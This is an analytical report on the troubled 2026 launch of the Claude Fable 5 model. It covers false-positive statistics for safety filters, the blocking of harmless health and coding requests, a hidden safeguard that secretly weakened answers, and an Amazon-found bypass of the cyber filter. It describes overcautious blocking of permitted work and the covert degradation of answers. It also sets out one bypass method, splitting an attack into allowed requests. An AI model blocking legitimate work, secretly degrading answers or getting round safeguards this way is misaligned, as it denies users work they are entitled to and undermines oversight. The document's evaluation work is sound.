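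Some attacks also defeat any test that judges requests separately. When Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1, it reported 11 possible bypasses. In ten of them, according to Anthropic, the testers had split the attack into defensive or educational requests that the company's policy allows. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. A request that belongs in the harmless set on its own can therefore belong in the harmful set as part of a sequence. A filter strict enough to catch every such request would also block a lot of ordinary work.

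### How many test cases a developer needs

A filter that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some in use. If its true false-positive rate is f, it gets through n independent harmless cases without a false stop with probability (1 − f)^n. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

If a filter makes no false stops in n test cases, its false-stop rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For example, if it makes none in 3,000 cases, the rate is below about 0.1%.

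The result holds only for the kind of request tested. A developer that wants the same assurance for each of 20 fields needs 60,000 cases, but even that is too few to be confident about all 20 at once. If the true rate in every field were exactly 0.1%, each field would have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one would pass is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer needs about 6,000 clean cases per field, or 120,000 in all.

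Requiring zero false stops also fails good filters. A filter with a true false-stop rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a 3,000-case test. A larger test that allows a few false stops is less likely to fail such a filter, and each combination of test size and allowed stops below still gives 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.1%.

| Harmless cases | False stops allowed | Chance that a filter with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
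|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 7,800 | 3 | 45% |
| 17,000 | 10 | 76% |

It takes more cases to estimate a rate than to show that it is below a limit. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the developer wants to know it to within a fifth, that is, between 0.08% and 0.12%:

n = 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0002² ≈ 96,000

The test would produce about 96 false stops. A developer needs roughly that many examples of any rare mistake to reach this precision, because the precision depends mainly on the number of mistakes and hardly on the number of correct decisions. If the mistake occurred in 1% of cases, the developer would need to test only about 9,500 cases.

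Shadow mode is the more practical way to make estimates because it takes far less work. In 96,000 real requests, reviewers need to read only the hundred or so that the filter flags, whereas practitioners who spent ten minutes on each written case would need 10,000 hours to write 60,000. It makes sense to use real traffic for the overall rate and for common subjects, and to have practitioners write cases on subjects that are rare in the traffic or that the developer expects to be difficult.

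These calculations assume that cases are independent, which is rarely true in practice. If one virologist writes ten requests about the same project, the filter is likely to treat them alike. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases in a group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 3,000 cases carry about as much information as 810 independent ones. A clean result would then show only that the rate is below about 0.37%. A test set should therefore have many writers who contribute a few cases each.

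For agents, the developer can treat each run as one trial and measure the share of harmless runs that the filter interrupts. If 59 independent harmless runs all finish without an interruption, the developer can be 95% confident that this share is below 5% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). Customers want to know this share, and estimating it this way requires no assumption about how mistakes cluster within a run.

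The same arithmetic applies to the harmful set. A filter that catches all 300 harmful cases has a miss rate below 1% on cases of that kind. Attackers will look for other kinds. A fixed set therefore can't replace human testers who adapt, though it can show that a new filter is no worse on known attacks.

### Why traffic to an older model may mislead

People use a more capable model differently. If Fable 5 can finish a task that Opus 4.8 could not, customers will give it longer tasks, with more files and steps that might trigger the filter. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 for this kind of work. Traffic from earlier models contains few examples of it because customers had little reason to try it.

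Old traffic also reflects the restrictions on earlier Claude models. A biologist who found them too weak or too cautious may have stopped using them, but would return for a much better one. Stored traffic also omits some business customers, whose agreements bar Anthropic from keeping their data. These customers may well include hospitals and banks, whose harmless requests can look alarming.

A more technical problem is that the developer has to fit the first stage of Fable 5's cyber filter to each model, because it is a probe that uses numbers from inside the model. For the public bug bounty, Anthropic trained a separate probe for Opus 4.8. To test a new probe, the developer must run the old conversations through the new model.

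Replaying a recorded question through a new model is easy. In a recorded agent run, though, the new model may choose a different first step, and everything recorded after that point no longer applies. The developer would have to rebuild the files and tools and let the new model do the task again, which is feasible for a few hundred runs but hardly for a month of traffic.

Old traffic is still useful. A filter that stops many harmless requests from last month will probably stop many next month too, so shadow mode is a good way to expose a bad filter. A good result is less conclusive, and the developer should check it against early customers' use of the new model. A small first stage of the public release, during which the developer reviews the filter's decisions daily, would provide a further check.

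### Who should label disputed cases

Reviewers may label the same request differently because some judge whether it is harmless and others judge whether the policy requires the filter to block it. The developer should record both judgements. If it counts only departures from the policy, it might conclude that a filter works perfectly even when the policy blocks so many harmless requests that an entire profession can't use the model.

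Anthropic's July and September tests used a language model to decide which sessions were defensive. This protects privacy and scales well, but the grading model may make the same mistakes as the filter. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 sessions are truly defensive and the filter blocks 50 of them. If the grader misclassifies 40 of those 50 as offensive, along with 20 of the other 950, then 940 sessions remain in the test, of which the filter blocked 10. The measured rate of wrongly blocked sessions is 1.1%, when the true rate is 5%. Human experts should therefore check a random sample of the sessions the grader excludes, as well as those it keeps.

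For the disputed cases, two practitioners from the field and one safety specialist could each give a label without knowing what the filter decided. Practitioners have reason to be lenient because they want the model to help them, and the developer's safety staff have reason to be strict because they would be blamed for an attack. If the three still disagree after discussion, the case should stay marked as disputed. The developer can then publish the rate of false stops as a range, so that readers can see how much it depends on judgement. With three clear false stops and 12 disputed ones in 3,000 cases, the range would be 0.1% to 0.5%.

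The correct label for a request can also change as widely available tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a model that could find it would have given attackers something new, whereas today any scanner detects it. The test set therefore needs a review before each launch.

### What release criteria could look like

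Before testing begins, the developer should decide which results would delay the launch. Otherwise, staff under pressure to release will find reasons to accept whatever rate they get. The limits in the table are only examples, and the right numbers depend on how dangerous the subject is and how good the fallback answer is.

| What the developer checks | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | False-positive rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
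| Each field in which the developer promotes the model | False-positive rate below 0.5%, with 95% confidence |
| Long harmless agent runs, in each field | Filter interrupts fewer than 5% |
| Each product surface | Every block produces a visible notice or a documented refusal |
| Harmful test set | New filter catches at least as many cases as the current one |
| Fields that the developer blocks on purpose | Developer names them publicly and gives the fallback rate for each |

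The limits apply to each field because an average can hide a failure in one field. If 19 of 20 equally common fields have a false-positive rate of 0.02% and the last has 2%, the average is about 0.12%, and the filter would meet a limit of 0.15% on the average.

The last row of the table matters most for a launch like Fable 5's. A limit on false positives would have been pointless in biology, since Anthropic meant the filter to stop most biology requests. But with a published fallback rate, a researcher or medical student would have known not to buy the model for biology.

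Developers may object that detailed results help attackers work out where the filter starts blocking. This is a good reason to keep the test cases secret, and perhaps to leave out results for narrow topics such as a particular toxin. It is a weak reason to withhold how often the filter blocks questions in a field as broad as biology or debugging, because anyone with an account can discover within an hour that it often does.

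A published limit also gives the people responsible for the filter a reason to choose easy test cases, so a separate team should keep the test set. That team should add new cases from complaints and recent traffic, and show the filter's builders only some of the cases. Outside evaluators already test how hard the filters are to bypass, and they could run the test set of harmless requests during the same visit.

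## The first weeks of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and took it offline late on Friday. In those four days, users complained that the filters stopped harmless requests, and AI researchers protested against a safeguard that weakened answers without any notice. Then the US government imposed export controls after researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity filter. These problems had different causes, though news reports often merged them into one story about a bad launch. The users were complaining about false positives, the opposite of the false negative that worried the government.

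### Harmless requests

Anthropic had warned users in the launch post that its filters were stricter than ideal and would sometimes stop benign requests. It had chosen to block most biology questions, so the filter was working as intended when a student asked about cells and got an answer from the weaker model.

Many of the blocked questions were very basic. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Fable 5 how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what the different types of cancer are, Claude quickly switched to Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, lists mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) among the subjects that triggered the filter in tests by Business Insider and The Verge.

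Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June and getting an answer from the weaker model. The next day, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. Anthropic may already have adjusted the filter by then, or the filter may have been inconsistent, and one repeated question isn't enough to tell which.

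Claburn (2026) collected complaints about the filter for The Register in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote on X that the filter flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The filter switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!".

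Famulare reported that Claude had not yet read any files or used any tools when this happened. Background text, such as a stored memory about disease, may have triggered the filter, but that is a guess.

Other users filed bug reports about Claude Code. One could not get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect. Another asked Anthropic to let Fable 5 work on laboratory management software that was not for research. Anthropic had not announced that it would block greetings or résumés, so those blocks seem to be mistakes even under the company's narrow definition of a false positive.

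An Anthropic spokesperson told The Register on 10 June that the company had made its safeguards too stringent and was working to reduce false positives in biology. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

These anecdotes show that the filter made such mistakes, but not how often, because people tend to post about the questions that failed rather than those that worked. Even a low rate could produce many complaints. Claburn cited an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users, and a false positive for only 1% of them would affect at least 180,000 people. He asked Anthropic how often the model refused requests but got no figure, and concluded that the true false-positive rate could be above or below 5%.

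### A measured rate for health questions

During those same four days, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston measured how often health questions triggered the switch. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5*, they took 500 questions from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of health questions that people type into search engines. They entered each question once, in a new chat on the Claude website, and recorded whether a notice of the switch appeared before any answer.

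Fable 5 passed 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. It began to answer another 21 before the filter cut it off. It answered the remaining 236 (47.2%) in full.

The filter stopped 27 of the 30 questions that contained the word "cancer", so Unutmaz's complaint was close to the truth. Fable 5 fully answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" but not "Can you survive ovarian cancer?". The filter often stopped questions about whether a disease is curable or how it will develop, but only one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment went to the weaker model. Fable 5 explained whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but the filter stopped the same question about low blood pressure.

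The researchers suggest that much of this pattern arises because health questions and dangerous biology share a vocabulary. Their data can't prove this, because the wording and the medical subject changed together from one question to the next.

Another weakness is that the researchers used the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which overrepresented some types. This probably matters little, because the rate stayed between 47% and 49% when they reweighted the results to match all 3,173 questions in the collection. They also did not independently judge whether each question was harmless, so they report a fallback rate, not a false-positive rate. For questions like these the two are probably almost the same, since it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing whether ovarian cancer is survivable.

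The result is compatible with Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions, but a patient could learn very little from that average. The researchers did not record Opus 4.8's answers, so the study can't show what users lost. The 21 interrupted answers may have been the worst outcome, since a medical answer that stops mid-sentence can leave out the qualification that would have come next.

### The hidden safeguard

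On page 13 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic described the hidden safeguard that made Fable 5's answers less useful to people developing frontier language models.

The system card listed several ways to do this. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before it reached the model. It could apply steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. Users had no direct way to tell whether any of these methods had affected their answers.

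The safeguard covered work such as preparing training data for large models, building systems that spread training over many computers, and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips. Anthropic's terms already forbade some of this work, and the company argued in the system card that the safeguard would avoid helping those "most willing to violate these terms". According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic later said the aim was to prevent foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to develop their own frontier models faster.

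Researchers began to object within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" that Anthropic could reduce his access to a leading model without telling him. Understanding AI's article describes the practical worry that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model. If Fable 5 did badly on a test of AI research, they would not know whether it lacked the skill or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

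Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would continue to use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others who tried to do the same, which would increase the company's lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI developers use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the restriction would hold back people who build AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

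Neyshabur's examples may fall outside the scope that Anthropic described, because a model for cancer research does not have to be a frontier language model. But outsiders could not easily check where the safeguard applied in practice, which is a good reason to object to hidden restrictions even when their stated scope is narrow.

Late on 10 June, about a day after the launch, Anthropic reversed the policy. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, requests flagged by the safeguard would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

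Willison quoted Anthropic as saying that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one. A person who sees a block can reword the request until something gets through, so the developer needs a wider filter to stop the reworded versions, and that filter also catches more harmless requests. Hiding the safeguard let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

The argument is sound but limited, and it is weakest against the people Anthropic was most worried about. A well-funded rival could give Fable 5 the same engineering problem twice, once with signs of frontier AI work and once without, and compare the answers. After the system card came out, rivals also knew to look for a difference. Academic researchers and small companies would be less likely to run such a comparison, so the secrecy probably misled them more than a determined competitor.

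Making the safeguard visible solved the trust problem, but Anthropic still restricted the same kind of work. Willison welcomed the change but wrote that dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better.

Anthropic also warned that the reversal would lead to more false positives. By September, though, it listed the visible classifier among its classifiers with the lowest false-positive rates, so any increase was probably small or temporary.

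Critics often combined the two complaints. Reece (2026) quoted the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who condemned the limits on AI research and the blocked medical questions in a single sentence. But the remedies conflicted. Reducing false positives required narrower filters, whereas Anthropic expected a visible safeguard to block more harmless requests than the hidden one had.

### The order of 12 June

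Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and has put at least $13 billion into the company since 2023. In the days after the launch, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and found a bypass, which Amazon promptly reported to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government then learned of the bypass almost by accident.

On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of frontier models from all developers. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

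The administration and Anthropic describe Friday, 12 June, differently. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but no further details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead places the 90-minute deadline after the formal order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m.

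Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, issued the order in a letter. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes the letter. Anthropic could not give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it did. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

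The order still allowed Americans to use the models. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

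*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress and past administrations had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses over a network. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that it is unclear what has been exported, because the model's weights stay in the United States while people abroad use its capabilities.

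### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic judged the bypass by what an attacker would gain from it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said the company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company said other public models could find them without a bypass. It called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of frontier models.

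That first statement left out the exploit code that Fable 5 had written in one case. Anthropic acknowledged it on 30 June, when it reported that even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, largely supported Anthropic. She had read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had used the model for the kind of work defenders need it to do. She works outside Anthropic, but the company had asked her to review the report.

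Officials put more weight on how Anthropic had behaved. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official complained that Anthropic knew someone could bypass the safeguards and released the model anyway. Another source said Anthropic first responded that the problem was not real and that the company would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (Washington Examiner) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, as saying that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. It also cites a Politico report that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued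 his case in three phone calls but failed to convince the officials.

The complaint that Anthropic knew a bypass was possible is weak. The company had said so publicly at launch, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection. If the possibility of a bypass were enough to rule out a release, no developer could release a model like this.

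The officials had a better argument, which was that the underlying model was unusually strong. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's filter matters more than the same gap in a weaker model's, even if the first people to exploit it find only trivial flaws. Anthropic's published comparison doesn't fully answer this argument, because it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and not what a skilled attacker might have achieved with the same technique on a harder target.

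The scale that Anthropic later proposed for grading bypasses has four criteria, which help to show what was missing from this dispute:

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do more than existing tools allow | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Anthropic called it narrow |
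| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes little skill or effort | No public assessment |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find the technique | No public assessment |

The government published no technical evidence of its own. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, but most of it comes from Anthropic.

In its June statement, Anthropic also presented many users' complaints that its safeguards were too broad as a sign that the safeguards were strong. Such complaints don't show strength, because a classifier that often confuses harmful and harmless requests can block a question about ovarian cancer and still miss an attack. The complaints were also largely about biology, which a different filter covered.

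### Distrust before the launch

The bypass was probably not the only reason for the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

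Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

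Officials also said Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order of 2 June on testing before release. But the framework the order called for did not yet exist when Fable 5 launched a week later, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. Neither side has published documents that would settle the dispute.

If these reports are right, the order is poor evidence of how dangerous the bypass was. Officials who already distrusted the company had reason to act on a flaw that they might otherwise have asked it to fix quietly. Sacks himself wrote that weekend that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved".

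### The return on 1 July

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials in Washington on 15 June. The talks had stalled by the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. By 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a way to judge how serious future bypasses are.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer filters. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners without a licence. Reddie notes that this covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This order makes sense because the partners had no use for a way around the cyber filter, since their version didn't have one, and because the government could inspect a list of named organisations more easily than it could assess a classifier.

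The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* cites a Reuters report that the government lifted them after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. The main change was the new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

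This fell far short of a filter that nobody could bypass. The 99% figure measures only how well the classifier stops one known technique and does not cover other techniques or false positives. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding work but did not say how much more.

The new, stricter classifier may have added little security. When it blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. So in the cases in Amazon's report, the classifier did little to hinder an attacker, but it kept programmers from using Fable 5 for some of their ordinary work. It makes more sense as a precaution against harder cases, in which Fable 5 might have found something that Opus 4.8 could not. It was also part of the agreement that allowed the model to return.

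New complaints followed within days. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in The Batch, reports that some users thought the model had become worse since June, with more limits on coding and blocks on basic biology questions. The coding complaint fits the change Anthropic had announced. The company had announced no change to the biology filter, so the users blocked on biology questions had probably run into the June restrictions, which many customers had barely had time to notice before the shutdown. Anthropic did not replace that filter until August.

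Anthropic answered on X that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8, and that it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately over the coming weeks. Subscribers also complained about the capacity limits on Fable 5. Anthropic moved the end of their access from 7 to 12 July but kept the stricter cyber filter.

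## How a bad start harms a release

Fable 5 came first on several public leaderboards when it launched, so its filters did not ruin its early scores, but they made those scores hard to interpret. The filters may also have hurt the release by making people think the model had become worse, sending customers to other suppliers, or driving away professionals whose work they blocked. Most of the evidence for these effects is weaker than the complaints suggest.

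### How evaluators scored blocked answers

When Fable 5 blocked a test question, the evaluator could mark it wrong, accept a fallback answer from Opus 4.8, or leave the question out. Marking it wrong measures what a customer gets without the fallback, and accepting the Opus answer measures what a customer gets with it. Leaving the question out comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself, but the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the ones removed.

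Artificial Analysis accepted the fallback answers and gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9, about five points ahead of the best model from any other company. Vals AI also turned on the fallback because it met so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026). *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a second set of Vals AI's scores, which count every refusal as a failure. Vals AI made the same comparison for the September update in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

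| Model and test | Score with fallback answers accepted | Score with them counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index (overall) | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work done by typing commands) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

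The choice hardly affected the overall index, but on GPQA Diamond it moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The two scores on that test differ by about 38 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of the questions.

SRE Bench is an example of how poorly either score can measure the model. (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) A fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two scores correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks, so Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 tasks with fallback were solved (16%). The tasks that triggered the filter may have been harder, so the model would not necessarily have scored 42% on the whole test without its filters. But a customer who read only the 10.69% score would probably underestimate the model badly.

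Some evaluators could not test the model at all. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed the foundation's private questions. This problem came from the monitoring rather than the filter.

Counting fallback answers keeps the developer's headline score high but can disappoint users later. A chemist who saw 93% on GPQA Diamond had good reason to expect Fable 5 to answer chemistry questions, but would have received many answers from Opus 4.8. The best remedy is to publish scores with and without fallback answers, along with the fallback rate, as Vals AI did in September.

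### Claims that the model got worse in July

After Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity filter, some users said Anthropic had "nerfed" it, a gaming term for deliberately weakening something. Tests from before and after the shutdown can show whether performance fell, but they can't by themselves show whether the model or the filter caused the drop.

Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, reports in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that Fable 5 solved 54.8% of the tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about ten points less than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that require diagnosing faults from a running system's logs and measurements, where its score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score on tasks that require connecting software systems fell by only two points. Mercor attributes the drop to the new filter, which flags harmless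 debugging more often.

Mercor's figures allow a rough check of that explanation. In June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, Fable 5 scored 26 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the diagnostic tasks. If every rerouted task scored like an average Opus task, the share rerouted to produce a 19.3-point loss would be:

19.3 ÷ 26 ≈ 74%

That share is very high, but no higher than the share of SRE Bench tasks on which Fable 5.1 later needed help. It would be lower if the filter mostly stopped tasks that only Fable 5 could solve, or if switching models halfway through a task ruined the work. The filter can therefore explain the whole drop, but Mercor doesn't report a fallback rate to confirm this.

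On APEX-Agents, a test of professional-services tasks, Fable 5 scored 43.3% in July, compared with 43.6% for the original version. This is evidence against a general decline in the model. The size of the drop depends on which June result is used, since Mercor's launch post reported 45.0% for Fable 5 at its highest effort setting, but even a drop of 1.7 points is small.

BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, reported a much larger fall, from 86.2 before the shutdown to 25.9 after the return, a drop of 70%. If the filter had blocked 70% of the tasks and BridgeBench had counted each block as a failure, the score would have fallen this much with no change in the model. Accepting Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked tasks should have prevented most of the drop, because Opus was a good coding model. Readers can therefore infer little about the model from the score without knowing how BridgeBench treated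 blocked answers.

Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, found mostly flat results over the same period. Blind votes are valuable here because a voter who expects a nerfed model can't mark it down on sight. Their weakness is that they are not sensitive to a modest rise in fallback. In June, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded a score of 1,665 for Fable 5 in Arena's coding category, 98 points above Opus 4.7. On the usual scale for such scores, a 98-point lead means winning about 63.7% of direct comparisons. Suppose the filter then sent an extra tenth of Fable's coding answers to a model no better than Opus 4.7, which would win half of those comparisons:

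0.9 × 63.7% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 62%

The lead would shrink by only about ten points. Flat votes are good evidence that the model answered most people's ordinary questions as well as before, but an engineer who spent all day on server logs could still have lost much of what made it worth buying.

The BridgeBench and Arena results can therefore both be accurate. Scores can collapse on a test full of material that triggers the filter, while the average over ordinary requests barely changes. Likewise, the average fallback rate is a poor guide to how often a virologist will see fallbacks.

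### How a reroute comes to look like a worse model

A user who doesn't notice the fallback will judge Fable 5 by Opus 4.8's answer. Anthropic labelled these answers in the chat applications, but Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so even professional evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

In a June thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one user advised others to check which model was active after each task. He complained that Claude kept switching him to Opus 4.8, which then failed to write critical security code. The switching continued even though he had been approved for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Another user replied that some downgrades were invisible, and a third corrected him. Downgrades under the safeguard on AI development had been invisible until Anthropic reversed that policy.

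Rumours spread easily in these conditions. Models give different answers to the same question, and people ask harder questions once they trust a model, so some users will always believe the model has got worse. A developer can normally reply that it has not changed anything, but Anthropic could not say this in July because it had just introduced a filter that it expected to block harmless code more often. The hidden safeguard had also given users reason to doubt that they were getting the full model when no notice appeared.

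The complaints in *Fable's Return and Fallout* show that some users believed there had been a decline, but not how many did or whether the belief changed what anyone bought.

### Research on trust after errors

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the model's performance, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

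This suggests that users may react to a few visible mistakes more strongly than their frequency justifies. But the participants chose between a model and a human, whereas most Fable 5 users who leave would choose another AI model, which also makes mistakes. A false positive also differs from a bad forecast because it is not evidence of how good the answers that get through are. And leaving can be reasonable, for example for a biologist who pays for the stronger model but has nearly all their questions sent to the weaker one.

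*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up study by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Fable 5 users had some control after a block, because they could edit the message or choose what happened next, but they could not overrule the filter. The study would suggest letting them do so, but a developer cannot safely give that control to strangers.

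In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley gave students a simulated flight task with an automatic aid that monitored for faults. An aid that gave false alarms harmed the students' use of the automation more than one that missed faults. The false alarms made students slower to act on an alarm and less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent.

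Experienced professionals may be more tolerant of false alerts. Wickens and colleagues (2009) found that nearly half of the conflict alerts they studied in American air traffic control were false, but they saw little evidence that controllers had begun to ignore alerts. Controllers know the system well and have their own view of the traffic, advantages that a new Fable 5 user lacked.

These studies apply only partly to Fable 5, because its filter acts whether or not the user pays attention to the alarm. But users can still stop taking its notices seriously. A programmer who has seen twenty pointless cybersecurity warnings will probably not stop to think when the next one points to something dangerous in the code.

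The most direct research is on refusals by chatbots. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. The type of response affected people's opinions much more than their reasons for asking did. General information without usable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. This supports Anthropic's choice of fallback, at least in the chat applications, since an Opus answer is often more complete than general information. It also suggests that the same filter will annoy users more if a developer leaves fallback off in the programming interface. But the participants were rating individual responses in a study, and they had not paid for the model or been refused in the middle of a week's work.

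None of this research measures how many customers stop using an AI model after a false positive. It gives good reason to expect some loss of trust, but no way to calculate the size of the loss.

### Developers and other suppliers

A company that builds on AI models has to choose a default, the model that handles a request unless someone picks another. The company tests a new model soon after launch, writes prompts that suit that model, and may not reconsider its choice of default for months. If the safety filter stops those first tests, the company may keep its old default even if the developer fixes the filter three weeks later.

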